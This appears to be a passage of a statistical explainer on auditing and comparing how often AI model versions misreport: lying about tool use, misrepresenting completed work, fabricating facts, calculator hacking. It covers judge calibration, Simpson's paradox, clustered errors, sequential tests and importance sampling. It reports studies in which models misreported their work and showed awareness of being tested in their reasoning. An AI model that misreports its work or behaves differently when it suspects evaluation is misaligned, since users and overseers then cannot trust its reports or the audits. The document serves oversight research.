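If an audit catches a larger share of one version's misreports than the other's, researchers can measure the audit's errors on each version and correct that version's observed misreport rate accordingly. For example, if the audit detects 40% of one version's misreports and 90% of the other's, dividing the observed rates of 0.04% and 0.045% by 0.4 and 0.9 gives the true rates of 0.1% and 0.05%. Testing the audit on ten to 20 known misreports from each version would usually reveal a detection gap that large. To find that many by reading interactions at random, people would have to check 10,000 to 20,000 from the worse version and twice as many from the better one.

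Small differences in false-alarm rates are much harder to measure. Crayton calculates that detecting a difference between rates of 20% and 30% takes about 292 negative cases for each prompt. In the running example, a difference of 0.04 percentage points reverses the ranking, and detecting it would take about a million labelled honest interactions from each version. Crayton also tried correcting one comparison with 48 calibration cases for each prompt. The resulting interval ran from −14.6 to +19.7 points, and Crayton concluded that, whenever feasible, rating the same cases under both prompts is better than a correction.

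PPI++ does not require measuring either error rate. It uses human labels of randomly chosen interactions from each version, so it stays unbiased even if the judge detects a larger share of misreports in one version than in the other. The table shows how many human labels of each version the running example would need, assuming that a judge that detects 80% of misreports has also graded an unlimited number of interactions.

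| Judge's false-alarm rate | Human labels of each version |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9,400 |
| 0.01% | 15,000 |
| 0.1% | 32,000 |
| 1% | 45,000 |
| No judge | 47,000 |

The smallest figure is rough because 9,400 labels would contain only about nine misreports from the worse version and five from the better one. Still, a judge with very few false alarms could replace most of the human work, while one that wrongly flags 1% of honest interactions would save almost none.

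Fiedler also notes that separate calibration doubles the labelling needed to compare two models, and that each new model generally needs a new set of labels. New ChatGPT versions have arrived about every nine weeks, so people might have to label tens of thousands of interactions six times a year. Fiedler allows a group of versions to share calibration once an auditor has shown that the judge is stable across them, but a later version may still behave differently.

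All these corrections rely on human labels being correct, but people also miss things. When two of Zhang and colleagues' annotators independently read the same 80 conversations, one reported 15 defects and the other nine, with eight in common. Seven of the eight disagreements were real defects that one annotator had missed. If people miss the same share of both versions' misreports, the corrected rates are too low but their ratio is still right. If one version's false claims are more convincing, people will miss more of them, and calibrating each version separately won't remove that bias from the corrected rates.

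## What if the versions did different work?

A version's record depends on its honesty and on its *deployment mix*, the users, tasks and tools it works with. In the running example so far, both versions do the same kind of work. If they don't, the more honest version can have the worse record, and an audit of 47,000 interactions per version will usually find this misleading difference statistically significant.

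### How the mix reverses a ranking

Suppose some of the work is chats and the rest is agentic tasks, in which the model takes many steps and uses tools. The more honest version misreports half as often as the other in each kind of work, but it does mostly agentic tasks.

| | Better version | Worse version |
|---|---|---|
| Misreport rate in agentic tasks | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Misreport rate in chats | 0.01% | 0.02% |
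| Agentic share of its work | 80% | 20% |
| Recorded rate | 0.162% | 0.096% |

The better version's recorded rate is 0.8 × 0.2% + 0.2 × 0.01% = 0.162%, which is higher than the worse version's rate of 0.2 × 0.4% + 0.8 × 0.02% = 0.096%. Statisticians call this reversal *Simpson's paradox*. If agentic tasks made up about 21% of both versions' work, the rates would be 0.05% and 0.1%, as in the running example.

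A smaller difference in the mix of tasks can also make the better version look worse. If 20% of the worse version's work is agentic, this happens once agentic tasks exceed about 45% of the better version's work. A developer could create such a gap by releasing a new version to programmers first. Users could also create it by giving their hardest tasks to the version they trust most, and a version that earned that trust by being honest would then have a worse record because of it.

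Overall averages can also hide a problem without reversing a ranking. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) examined whether making a model less biased about one attribute made it more biased about others. There was no such side effect when the results were analysed without regard to context, but in ambiguous contexts, bias about physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability grew significantly worse.

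### Clusters of users and tasks

Even when two versions have the same mix of chats and agentic tasks, a few users can dominate a record. One customer with a broken search tool may set off the same false claim dozens of times. The standard correction for clustered responses assumes equal clusters with a known correlation. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, uses a method from the social sciences that needs neither assumption:

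SE² = SE₀² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

Here SE₀ is the standard error for independent interactions, s is 1 for a misreport and 0 otherwise, and s̄ is the recorded rate. The sum runs over all pairs of different interactions from the same user, counting each pair in both orders.

When misreports are rare and no user supplies much of the traffic, the standard error of the misreport count depends almost entirely on the pairs in which both interactions contain a misreport. The auditor can then estimate it by counting the misreports from each user, squaring the counts, adding the squares and taking the square root of the total. If 47 misreports come from 47 different users, the standard error is √47, or about 7. If 20 come from one user and the other 27 from 27 different users, it is √(20² + 27), or about 21.

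Corrections of that size occur in practice. When Miller tested Anthropic models on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. The required sample grows with the square of the standard error, so anyone who ignored the clusters would underestimate the number of questions needed by a factor of about nine. On RACE-H, another reading test, the clustered standard error was only 10% larger. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60% too small, which would mean they need roughly three to six times as much data as those errors imply.

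One could instead model the clusters by giving each one its own random shift. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) points out that such a model assigns the same degree of clustering to every group, whereas Miller's formula takes it directly from the data. The formula is therefore safer for misreports, since one customer's false claims may all have one cause while another's are unrelated.

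### Why more audits in the same period may not help

A search tool that fails for a day can affect every user at once, and so can a product change or a news event. The random-shift model also describes these effects, with the period as the cluster:

recorded rate = p + u + e

Here p is the version's long-run base rate, u is a shift shared by every interaction in the period, and e is the chance error from auditing only n of them. If the shifts have a standard deviation of τ, the variance of the record is

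τ² + p(1 − p)/n

The second term shrinks as n grows, but the first does not contain n. All the audited interactions carry the same u, so averaging more of them leaves u unchanged. When two versions serve in different periods, their shifts are independent and the variance of the difference between their records is

2τ² + [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/n

Suppose τ is 0.02 percentage points, a fifth of the worse version's base rate. The measured difference then has a standard error of at least 0.028 points, however many interactions the auditor checks. The true difference of 0.05 points is less than 1.96 standard errors, so even an unlimited audit would detect it less than half the time. An auditor who ignores the shifts risks finding differences between equally honest versions. The table shows both risks, using a base rate of 0.075% for the equally honest pair.

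| Audits of each version | False positives if the auditor ignores the shifts | Power if the auditor allows for them |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 11% | 18% |
| 47,000 | 30% | 32% |
| 1 million | 79% | 42% |

Spreading the audits over several periods reduces the first variance term to 2τ²/T, where T is the number of periods for each version. With two periods, no number of audits gives 80% power. With four, the auditor needs about 126,000 audits of each version, and with ten, about 63,000. These figures assume that the shifts are independent across periods. A change that lasts for a version's whole deployment affects every period, so sampling more periods will not average it out.

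If both versions serve in the same period and the period raises or lowers their misreport rates by the same amount, that shift cancels when the auditor subtracts one rate from the other. If the period multiplies both rates by the same factor, the difference between them changes, but their ratio and ranking stay the same.

Williams and colleagues found signs that these shifts are large in ChatGPT. They compared how much weekly misbehaviour rates varied within each deployment with how much they changed between adjacent deployments. The median variation was greater within deployments than between them. Above the 75th percentile, variation between deployments was greater, so the biggest changes came with new versions. They left out GPT-5.4, for which they had only two weeks of data.

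The finding is confounded because OpenAI changed the system prompt (the standing instructions that accompany every conversation) and made other adjustments while a model was in use. Since a version consists of weights and settings, some of the variation within a deployment is variation between versions. Chance probably contributes too. The GPT-5.2 sample works out to about 27,000 conversations a week, in which calculator hacking would appear only about three times. The size of τ therefore remains uncertain, but a comparison of one week of one version with one week of the next could easily reflect differences between the weeks more than differences between the versions.

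### Four remedies and their assumptions

| Remedy | What the auditor or developer does | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Sends users to one version or the other at random during the same weeks | Both versions can serve real users, who don't change their requests because of the version they get |
| Standardisation | Measures each version's rate in every kind of work, then averages the rates using one common mix | Within each kind of work, both versions faced equally risky interactions |
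| Reweighting | Gives more weight to interactions that are under-represented in a version's record | The recorded features capture every important difference, and both versions did some of every kind of work |
| Replay | Gives both versions the same prompts | The simulation matches real use, and the prompts resemble those the versions will meet |

Random assignment is the strongest remedy because it balances even the differences that nobody recorded, and running both versions over the same period removes most variation over time. But it exposes users to a version that may be worse, and it cannot inform a decision made before release. If the developer assigns whole users, the auditor must allow for clusters of interactions from the same user. Assigning single messages avoids most of that problem, but each version then continues conversations that the other has partly written.

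Standardisation works on existing records. Applied to the reversed example with a common mix of 21% agentic tasks, it gives misreport rates of 0.05% for the better version and 0.1% for the other, which is the correct order. With about 46,000 audits of each version, there is an 80% chance of a significant result in the right direction after standardisation, and an 80% chance of one in the wrong direction without it. These figures are approximate, because the better version's 9,200 audited chats would contain only about one misreport.

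The reversal can reappear inside a category that is too broad, for example if "agentic" covers both five-minute and five-hour tasks and one version gets most of the long ones. In this example the better version leads in both kinds of work, so it ranks first under any common mix. If each version led in one kind, the ranking could depend on the mix, so the auditor should choose the mix before seeing the results.

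Reweighting gives each interaction a weight equal to its kind's share of the target mix divided by its share of the record. With only two kinds of work, the result is the same as standardisation. With many features, such as language, tool and conversation length, the auditor can estimate the weights with a statistical model instead of filling hundreds of separate categories. The price is usually a loss of precision, which the *effective sample size* summarises:

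effective n = (Σw)² / Σw²

Suppose the auditor has 10,000 audits of each version and wants to know how each would do on the other's mix of tasks. For the better version, agentic tasks get a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 and chats get a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4. For the worse version, the weights are reversed. The effective sample size is about 3,100 in both cases.

That formula is a poor guide when misreports are rare, because it assumes that all interactions vary equally. Here the variance is about 20 times as large in agentic tasks as in chats. The better version's reweighted record is as precise as about 11,400 audits taken directly from the target mix, because the heavy weights fall on chats, where the variance is low. The worse version's record is only as precise as about 2,500 such audits. An auditor should therefore calculate the variance within each kind of work and use the effective sample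 size only as a warning.

Neither standardisation nor reweighting removes a shift that affects all of one version's interactions. If the versions were in use during different months, a shift specific to one month affects every interaction in that version's record, however the interactions are weighted.

### When pairing prompts adds power

Replay matches the two mixes exactly, and comparing the versions prompt by prompt can also reduce the number of audits. Miller shows that pairing lowers the variance of the difference by

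2 × Cov(x₁, x₂)/n

where x₁ and x₂ are the two versions' probabilities of misreporting on a given prompt, and Cov is their covariance, which is positive when the same prompts are risky for both. If every prompt carries the same risk, the covariance is zero and pairing adds no power. In the running example, the saving depends on how concentrated the risk is:

| Prompts that carry all the risk | Worse version's rate on them | Better version's rate on them | Prompts needed |
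|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.1% | 0.05% | 47,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 10% | 5% | 44,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100% | 50% | 16,000 |

Pairing therefore saves little unless a small set of prompts reliably produces misreports in both versions.

Pairing saves more on ordinary benchmarks, where both models tend to fail on the same hard questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the variance of a paired difference was usually close to the variance of a single model's score, which is about half the variance of an unpaired comparison between two similar models. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, pairing reduces the smallest significant difference from 11 percentage points to 8. Also averaging several answers to each problem reduces it to between 2 and 4, because most of the remaining variation is between a model's answers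 to the same problem.

When misreports are rare, collecting several answers to each prompt reduces the number of prompts needed but not the number of audits. If only one prompt in 100 can lead to a misreport, collecting ten answers to each prompt cuts the prompts needed from 44,000 to about 5,100, but the auditor then has to check 51,000 responses from each version. This is worthwhile for an auditor who has plenty of computing power but few realistic prompts.

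### How well replay predicts real use

Williams and colleagues ran the largest published test of replay. For each of three releases, they compared the old and new versions' simulated rates of nine categories of disallowed content, such as hate and extremism. The simulations correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 cases where the rate in real use changed by a factor of at least 1.5. A conventional test, built from prompts that had caused trouble before, was right in 7.

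None of those 13 cases is a misreport. Across all tracked categories with changes that large, including misreports, the simulation was right 84% of the time. With only 13 cases, the true figure behind the 92% could also be as low as about 67%. For changes smaller than a factor of 1.5, the direction was right in eight of 14 cases in Williams and colleagues' results, little better than chance.

Predicting the size of a rate is harder. Before looking at GPT-5.4's behaviour in use, the researchers registered the hypothesis that simulation would beat the simple forecast that nothing would change from GPT-5.2. The results did not support it (p = 0.66). Simulation did better in 11 of 20 categories, but not on average. For the seven kinds of misreport, the two forecasts missed GPT-5.4's measured rates by these factors:

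| Category | Simulation | Assuming no change |
|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 1.04 | 3.2 |
| Misrepresenting work completion | 1.1 | 1.01 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 1.4 | 1.01 |
| Claiming background work | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Claiming real-world experience | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Calculator hacking | 21 | 3.2 |

The simulation predicted the tripling of lies about tools almost exactly, which the no-change forecast could not do. In five of the seven categories, though, the simulation was further off than the no-change forecast. For calculator hacking, it predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, but the rate in use was 35.2.

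To find the source of these errors, the researchers also simulated GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment. This simulation used the same version and source of prompts as real use, so any gap between the two must come from the simulated environment or from chance. Comparing it with the simulation on GPT-5.2's prompts shows the effect of the change in prompts. The environment caused most of the largest errors, including most of the error for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect that the main fault was a sampling system that differed from ChatGPT's, and they have since corrected it.

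If an environment error changes both versions' misreport rates by the same factor, it harms a comparison less than a forecast. But if the environment suppresses misreports in both versions, there are few cases to compare, much as when an audit has a low detection rate. Suppressing them in only one version can make the less honest version look more honest.

Agentic work is the hardest to simulate, because a tool's response depends on files and websites that change. Letting an unreleased version act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model imitate the tools, with access to the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only network services. When the imitating model had these resources, a model asked to tell real from simulated work picked the simulated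 work as real 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without them, it did so 11.6% of the time.

OpenAI's coding simulation of Sol and Astra used the same approach, which removed the differences in the mix of work that would distort a comparison of their live traffic. Sol had 73 severe flags and Astra had 34, a far larger difference than chance would explain. But the judge mistook Astra's simulated work for real work only 42.6% of the time. Astra's reasoning also showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of tasks, and Sol's in 2.8%, which could have exaggerated Astra's advantage. When OpenAI kept only the tasks in which neither version's reasoning showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags. This check can't rule out awareness that a version doesn't write down.

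Replay also limits the comparison to the mix of work in the old prompts. Williams and colleagues regenerate one response at a time, so their method does not show how users would adapt to the new version over a conversation. They suggest that using only the most recent conversations might reduce the error from changing prompts, though their main evidence is the confounded weekly data.

### Public conversations as a substitute

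Outside auditors can replay prompts too, if they can find realistic ones. Williams and colleagues tested WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users agreed to publication in exchange for free access to ChatGPT. They had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each answer 100,000 of its prompts. Forecasts from these answers missed the rates in real use by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two versions would do better 63.9% of the time, which is better than chance but weak evidence for retiring a version.

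Hiding the chain of thought from the grader increased the average error only from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold in the categories that normally depend on it, and the difference was not statistically significant. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five OpenAI models and found that the effect varied by category. The error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled without the chain of thought.

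Researchers can also use public prompts to compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four developers and asked GPT-5.4 to flag any misaligned behaviour. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic auditing tool that stages test conversations, and the two methods ranked those models almost identically (a rank correlation of 0.97). Sheahan and Carroll caution that both methods may just be tracking general quality, and that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI models. The agreement is therefore weak evidence about misreports in particular.

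The results on agentic behaviour matter more for misreports. Sheahan and Carroll classed six of the seven kinds of misreport in the ChatGPT study, all except claims of real-world experience, as most relevant to agentic work. WildChat's errors for these six were about 37 times as large as for the other categories. This is hard to reconcile with the same post's average error of 3.6-fold across all misalignment categories, so a few extreme misses may account for much of the 37-fold difference. Still, WildChat could be expected to do poorly in these categories, because about two-thirds of its conversations in the sample have no more than two user messages, and 3% consist of a single greeting. Reweighting cannot fix this, because WildChat contains hardly any of the long, tool-heavy tasks that would need the extra weight.

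## Can the same answer be reached with fewer audits?

A developer who only needs to know which of two versions is worse can stop auditing as soon as one has five more misreports than the other. In the running example, this rule takes about 9,400 audits of each version on average and picks the wrong version about 3% of the time. Setting the number of audits in advance would take about 21,000 audits of each version for the same error rate. If an automatic flagger screens the interactions first, people have to read only a few hundred of them, but the ranking is then reliable only if the flagger misses about the same share of each version's misreports.

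### Stopping at a lead of five

*Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) introduced a test with no fixed number of observations. The tester updates the likelihood ratio of two hypotheses after every observation and stops when the ratio passes an upper or a lower limit.

An auditor checks equal numbers of interactions from two versions, A and B, to decide which is worse. With a rate ratio of 2, each misreport comes from the worse version with probability 2/3. A misreport by A is therefore twice as probable if A is worse than if B is. It doubles the likelihood ratio of "A is worse" to "B is worse", and a misreport by B halves it. Honest interactions cancel out as long as the auditor checks the versions equally often. If A has d more misreports than B, the likelihood ratio is 2ᵈ.

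A lead of five gives a ratio of 32. If the auditor initially suspected both versions equally, the odds are now 32 to 1 that the leader is the worse one, so the auditor is wrong one time in 33. The worse version's lead grows by an average of 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 per misreport, and when the test ends it averages 5 × 32/33 − 5 × 1/33, or about 4.7. The test therefore takes about 14 misreports on average. One audit of each version yields 0.0015 misreports on average, so 14 misreports take about 9,400 audits of each.

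Finding only which version is worse, with a 5% error rate, takes a fixed sample of about 16,200 audits of each version. The table compares the two approaches at equal error rates.

| Stop at a lead of | Wrong version chosen | Average misreports | Average audits of each version | Fixed sample with the same error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11% | 7 | 4,700 | 8,900 |
| 4 | 5.9% | 11 | 7,100 | 14,700 |
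| 5 | 3.0% | 14 | 9,400 | 21,000 |
| 7 | 0.8% | 21 | 13,800 | 35,000 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 30 | 20,000 | 57,000 |

These are averages, and single runs vary a lot. About one run in seven ends after the first five misreports, because all five come from the same version. About one in 20 needs more than 32 misreports, roughly the number the fixed sample of 21,000 would produce. An auditor with a firm budget may therefore run out of audits before reaching a verdict.

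### The minimum number of audits

Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that no test with error rates as low needs fewer observations on average. For two versions audited equally, the minimum is

average audits of each ≥ (1 − 2α) × ln[(1 − α)/α] / I

where α is the chance of choosing the wrong version and I is the average information from one audit of each. When misreports are rare, I is very nearly (p₁ − p₂) × ln(p₁/p₂), which is 0.0005 × 0.693, or about 0.000347, in the running example. For a 5% error rate the numerator is 0.9 × ln 19 = 2.65, and the minimum is about 7,650 audits of each version. *Bayes, E-values, and Testing* (2026) derives a similar relation for likelihood-ratio tests in general, in which the average stopping time is roughly the logarithm of the threshold divided by the information per observation.

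The lead-of-five rule already uses the fewest audits possible for its 3% error rate, because the lead changes by one at a time and cannot overshoot five. An error rate of exactly 5% would require a lead of 4.25, but a lead must be a whole number. A developer who accepts 5% could instead choose at random between a lead of four and a lead of five before starting. With the odds set to give a 5% error rate overall, this takes about 7,800 audits of each version.

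So a better stopping rule cannot reduce the number of audits much further. The minimum applies to an auditor who draws interactions at random and records only whether each contains a misreport. Using fewer audits than that requires extra information, such as an easily obtained signal of which interactions to examine more closely.

### If the versions are nearly equal

The 3% error rate holds only if the worse version misreports twice as often as the better one. The next table keeps the worse version's rate at 0.1% and the required lead at five, and varies the better version's rate.

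| True rate ratio | Wrong version chosen | Average misreports | Average audits of each version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.03% | 7.5 | 6,200 |
| 2 | 3% | 14 | 9,400 |
| 1.5 | 12% | 19 | 11,500 |
| 1.2 | 29% | 23 | 12,800 |
| 1 | neither is worse | 25 | 12,500 |

At a ratio of 1.2 the developer keeps the worse version 29% of the time, but each such mistake exposes users to only a third as many extra misreports as it would at a ratio of 2. If those extra misreports are too few to matter, the difference lies inside Bechhofer's indifference zone and the rule is good enough. If they do matter, keeping the error rate at 3% takes a lead of 19 and about 107,000 audits of each version. Reaching that lead would take an average of 19², or 361, misreports and about 180,000 audits of each version if the two were equally honest. A developer using such a rule should set an upper limit on the number of audits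 and treat reaching it as a sign that either version will do.

Clustered misreports are a more serious problem, because a single customer could produce the entire lead of five. Counting each customer at most once protects against this but discards some information. Early stopping also distorts the recorded rates. A run that ends with five misreports to none has an infinite recorded ratio, which the developer should not quote as an estimate of the true ratio.

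### How repeated looks create false positives

An auditor who follows the lead-of-five rule will always name one version as worse, even when the two are equally honest, so the result cannot support a published claim that they differ. If the auditor instead repeats the coin-flip test as the record grows and stops at the first significant result, each extra test adds another chance of a false positive.

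In 1974, the statistician Klim McPherson showed that in one medical-trial scenario, testing the accumulating data ten times raises a 5% false-positive risk to nearly 20%, according to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*. In the running example, suppose both versions misreport in 0.075% of interactions and the auditor repeats the coin-flip test after every misreport. By the 30th misreport, after about 20,000 audits of each version, there is a 13% chance that at least one test has been significant. A single test at that point would have had a false-positive risk below 5%.

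The risk of a false positive keeps rising as long as the auditor keeps checking the results. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) notes that this risk reaches 100% in theory if the sample can grow without limit. Even under a more cautious stopping rule, the paper finds that the risk is more than twice the intended level by 10,000 observations. *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform* (2023) reports the same pattern in 10,000 simulated comparisons of two identical groups with yes-or-no outcomes.

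One remedy is to fix the number and timing of the looks at the data in advance, as McPherson stressed, and to use a stricter threshold for each. In his scenario, ten tests with a threshold of 1.07% each keep the overall risk of a false positive at 5%. This suits an auditor with a set budget and schedule, but not one monitoring a deployment with no planned end.

### Anytime-valid tests

An *anytime-valid* test keeps the false-positive risk below the chosen level no matter how often the auditor checks the results or when they stop. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) explains the method as a series of bets against the hypothesis of no difference.

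An auditor who suspects that version A is less honest starts with an imaginary dollar. Before each misreport arrives, the auditor bets a third of the current total, at even odds, that it will come from A. A misreport by A multiplies the total by 4/3, and one by B multiplies it by 2/3. If the versions are equally honest, these are fair bets, so the expected total stays at one dollar. A theorem called *Ville's inequality* then limits the chance of ever reaching $20 to one in 20. The auditor can therefore check the total after every misreport and declare a difference if it reaches $20, with a false-positive risk of at most 5%.

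Those multipliers are likelihood ratios that compare the hypothesis that one version misreports twice as often as the other with the hypothesis that both misreport equally often. *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) points out that a test based on such ratios is Wald's test without the lower limit. The auditor can therefore reject the hypothesis of no difference but never accept it.

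An auditor who doesn't suspect either version in advance can split the dollar, betting half on each version being the less honest one. If one version misreports twice as often as the other, the total reaches $20 after an average of about 45,000 audits of each. The fixed test needs 47,000 for 80% power, so the auditor can check the results at any time and still need about as many audits on average. Under a strict limit of 47,000 audits, however, the betting test finds the difference only about two-thirds of the time, compared with 80% for the fixed test. Its advantage is that an auditor with no result yet can continue.

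The best stake depends on how much the two rates differ. Staking a third of the money is best for a rate ratio of 2, but if the true ratio is below about 1.4, the money tends to shrink and the auditor may never find the difference. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026), a method for testing how well models read financial charts, adjusts the stakes to the results so far, so the tester doesn't have to guess the size of the effect. Its false-positive guarantee holds whatever the reason for stopping, including that "the budget ran out". When results are not independent, it bets on whole episodes instead of single answers, and an auditor of misreports could likewise place one bet per customer.

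Richter and colleagues' own test compares two versions of a model on the same prompts. They removed the safety training from three small open models in steps and measured the toxicity of the answers. For Llama 3 8B, the test detected even the mildest changes almost 80% of the time within 2,000 samples, and false positives stayed below 5%. They say the test needs hundreds of prompts, but toxicity scores vary with every answer, whereas if answers are scored only as honest or misreported, a prompt that both versions answer honestly leaves the money unchanged. Their method also caps the stakes, so each misreport less than doubles the money, and reaching $20 takes at least five. In the running example, five misreports take more than 3,000 prompts on average, even if all five count in the right direction.

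Software companies already use such tests on new releases. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (2022) describes a system at Netflix that monitors a new release on a small group of users and stops the trial automatically if performance gets worse. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) adapts the approach to counts of errors and failures, which are similar to counts of misreports. The main difference is that software logs errors automatically, whereas someone has to check whether a model's claim is true.

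### Screening first and reading only the flags

All of these tests need confirmed misreports. If an audit catches 80% of misreports and wrongly flags 1% of honest interactions, the two versions get such similar numbers of unconfirmed flags that a lead of five flags would point to the wrong version about 45% of the time.

People can remove the false alarms by reading every flagged interaction. The comparison then needs about 59,000 interactions from each version, the same as with no false alarms. The flagger marks 637 of the worse version's interactions and 613 of the better one's, so people read about 600 per version instead of 59,000. They confirm about 47 misreports by the worse version and 24 by the better one.

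| Flagger | Interactions screened per version | Interactions people read per version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 47,000 |
| 95% detection, 5% false alarms | 50,000 | 2,500 |
| 80% detection, 1% false alarms | 59,000 | 600 |
| 50% detection, 0.1% false alarms | 94,000 | 130 |

False alarms now only add reading time. The cheapest flagger depends on how much a human review costs relative to an automatic check. If a review costs 500 times as much, the last flagger in the table is the cheapest, even though it misses half the misreports.

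Early stopping and flagging can be combined. If the developer uses the 80% flagger and applies the lead-of-five rule to confirmed misreports, it screens about 11,700 interactions from each version, and people read about 125 of those per version, or roughly 250 in total. The resulting choice is right 97% of the time.

However, using a flagger does not reduce the number of interactions that must be screened, because it can only find misreports the versions have already made. The method also assumes that the flagger catches the same share of each version's misreports.

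### Reading some of the unflagged interactions

In a *stratified audit*, people read a sample of the flagged interactions and a sample of the rest. The auditor estimates the misreport rate in each group and combines the two:

base rate = (share flagged) × (rate among flagged) + (share unflagged) × (rate among unflagged)

Equivalently, each misreport gets a weight equal to the number of interactions it stands for. Suppose the flagger screens a million interactions from the worse version and flags 10,790. People read 2,240 of these, about one in five, and 11,200 of the 989,210 unflagged ones, about one in 88. They can expect to find 166 misreports among the flagged interactions they read and two among the unflagged ones. The 166 stand for about 800 misreports and the two for about 200, for a total of 1,000 in a million, or 0.1%.

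These sample sizes follow from a standard rule for keeping the variance low, which divides the reading in proportion to each group's share of the interactions multiplied by its standard deviation. Misreports are about 370 times as common among the flagged interactions, but the unflagged group is so large that it still gets five-sixths of the reading. With a very large pool of screened interactions, people would have to read about 13,400 interactions from each version for the usual power and significance level. Without a flagger, they would have to read 47,000. PPI++ with the same flagger would still require 45,000, because there people labelled a random sample in which only about one interaction in 100 was flagged.

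The estimate stays unbiased even if the flagger catches different shares of the two versions' misreports. But ensuring this means reading about 13,400 interactions per version instead of about 600. The larger figure is approximate because the unflagged sample would contain only about two misreports by the worse version and one by the better. Finding one more by the worse version in that sample would raise its estimated misreport rate by almost a tenth.

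In *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Hsu and Shekhar (2026) studied the related problem of choosing which benchmark questions to give a new model. They used older models' results to predict how the new model would do on each question, then corrected the predictions with the answers they observed, weighting each correction in inverse proportion to the chance of choosing that question. Their confidence intervals stay valid even if the evaluator uses the results so far to decide when to stop.

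A preliminary study found that evidence accumulates more slowly when some questions have a very small chance of being selected. A rarely chosen question carries a huge weight when it is chosen, so a valid test has to bet cautiously throughout. On some datasets, choosing questions uniformly at random beat the study's more elaborate rules. The study concerned correct answers, which are much more common than misreports, but the unflagged interactions in a stratified audit pose the same problem. An auditor who almost never reads them saves effort at first but then depends on a few heavily weighted misreports.

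### Sampling from a less honest model

A developer can also make misreports more common on purpose, as long as the calculation corrects for it. *Importance sampling* draws responses from a different model that misbehaves more often, then weights each one by how likely the model under study was to produce it:

estimated rate = (1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Here k is the number of responses, h is 1 if response xᵢ contains the behaviour and 0 otherwise, p is the response's probability under the model being studied, and q is its probability under the misbehaving model. If the misbehaving model is 1,000 times as likely as the studied model to give a certain harmful answer, that answer counts as one-thousandth of a case. The average is unbiased as long as the misbehaving model can produce every response that the studied model can.

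In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) built such unsafe models by adding a fixed pattern, associated with harmful answers, to the model's internal activity while it writes. A few very large weights can dominate the estimate if the unsafe model differs too much from the original, so the researchers also mixed the two models' word probabilities, or let the unsafe model write the opening and the original model finish. They tuned these settings on a tenth of the questions to keep the estimate's variance low.

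Tests of the method used five small open models and 313 requests for harmful content. Estimates from 1,000 weighted samples generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary ones. The method could estimate probabilities near one in 10,000 from 500 samples, whereas 500 ordinary samples would miss behaviour that rare about 95% of the time. It also worked for flattery and invented facts, which are closer to misreports, and its advantage was greatest for the rarest behaviour.

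Across their tests, Angell and colleagues needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling. If the same reduction held for misreports in ordinary traffic, the running example would need about 2,400 to 4,700 responses from each version instead of 47,000, but nobody has shown that it would. Angell and colleagues estimated the risk for one question at a time, and they chose leading questions because a typical harmless prompt has a negligible chance of producing the behaviour.

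The risk also changed greatly with the wording. The researchers had another model rephrase 309 of the harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to make them more effective. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the chance of a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the riskiest rewording. An auditor therefore can't learn much about a version's base rate from an accurate estimate for a single prompt, and would need many realistic prompts. Importance sampling does not reduce the random variation caused by which prompts are sampled. If all the risk comes from one prompt in 100, as in one of the paired comparisons above, the auditor needs about 780 prompts even if the method gives both versions' exact probabilities on each.

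The method requires access to the model's weights, which most outside auditors lack. Errors by the judge that labels the responses also carry over into the method's estimates. The experiments covered only single answers from models that do not reason before answering, so the method is untested on long agentic tasks, where many misreports occur.

### Climbing towards rare behaviour from outside

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes RareTrap, a method that needs only a model's answers. It replaces one search for a very rare event with several searches for less rare ones. RareTrap turns random numbers into prompts using the vocabulary of a small separate model, the *surrogate*. The researchers send 1,000 of these prompts to the model under study and score how extreme each response is. They keep the prompts that produced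 the most extreme tenth of responses, which sets a cutoff score. They then make small random changes to those prompts and accept only changes whose responses stay above the cutoff. Then they repeat these steps with a higher cutoff.

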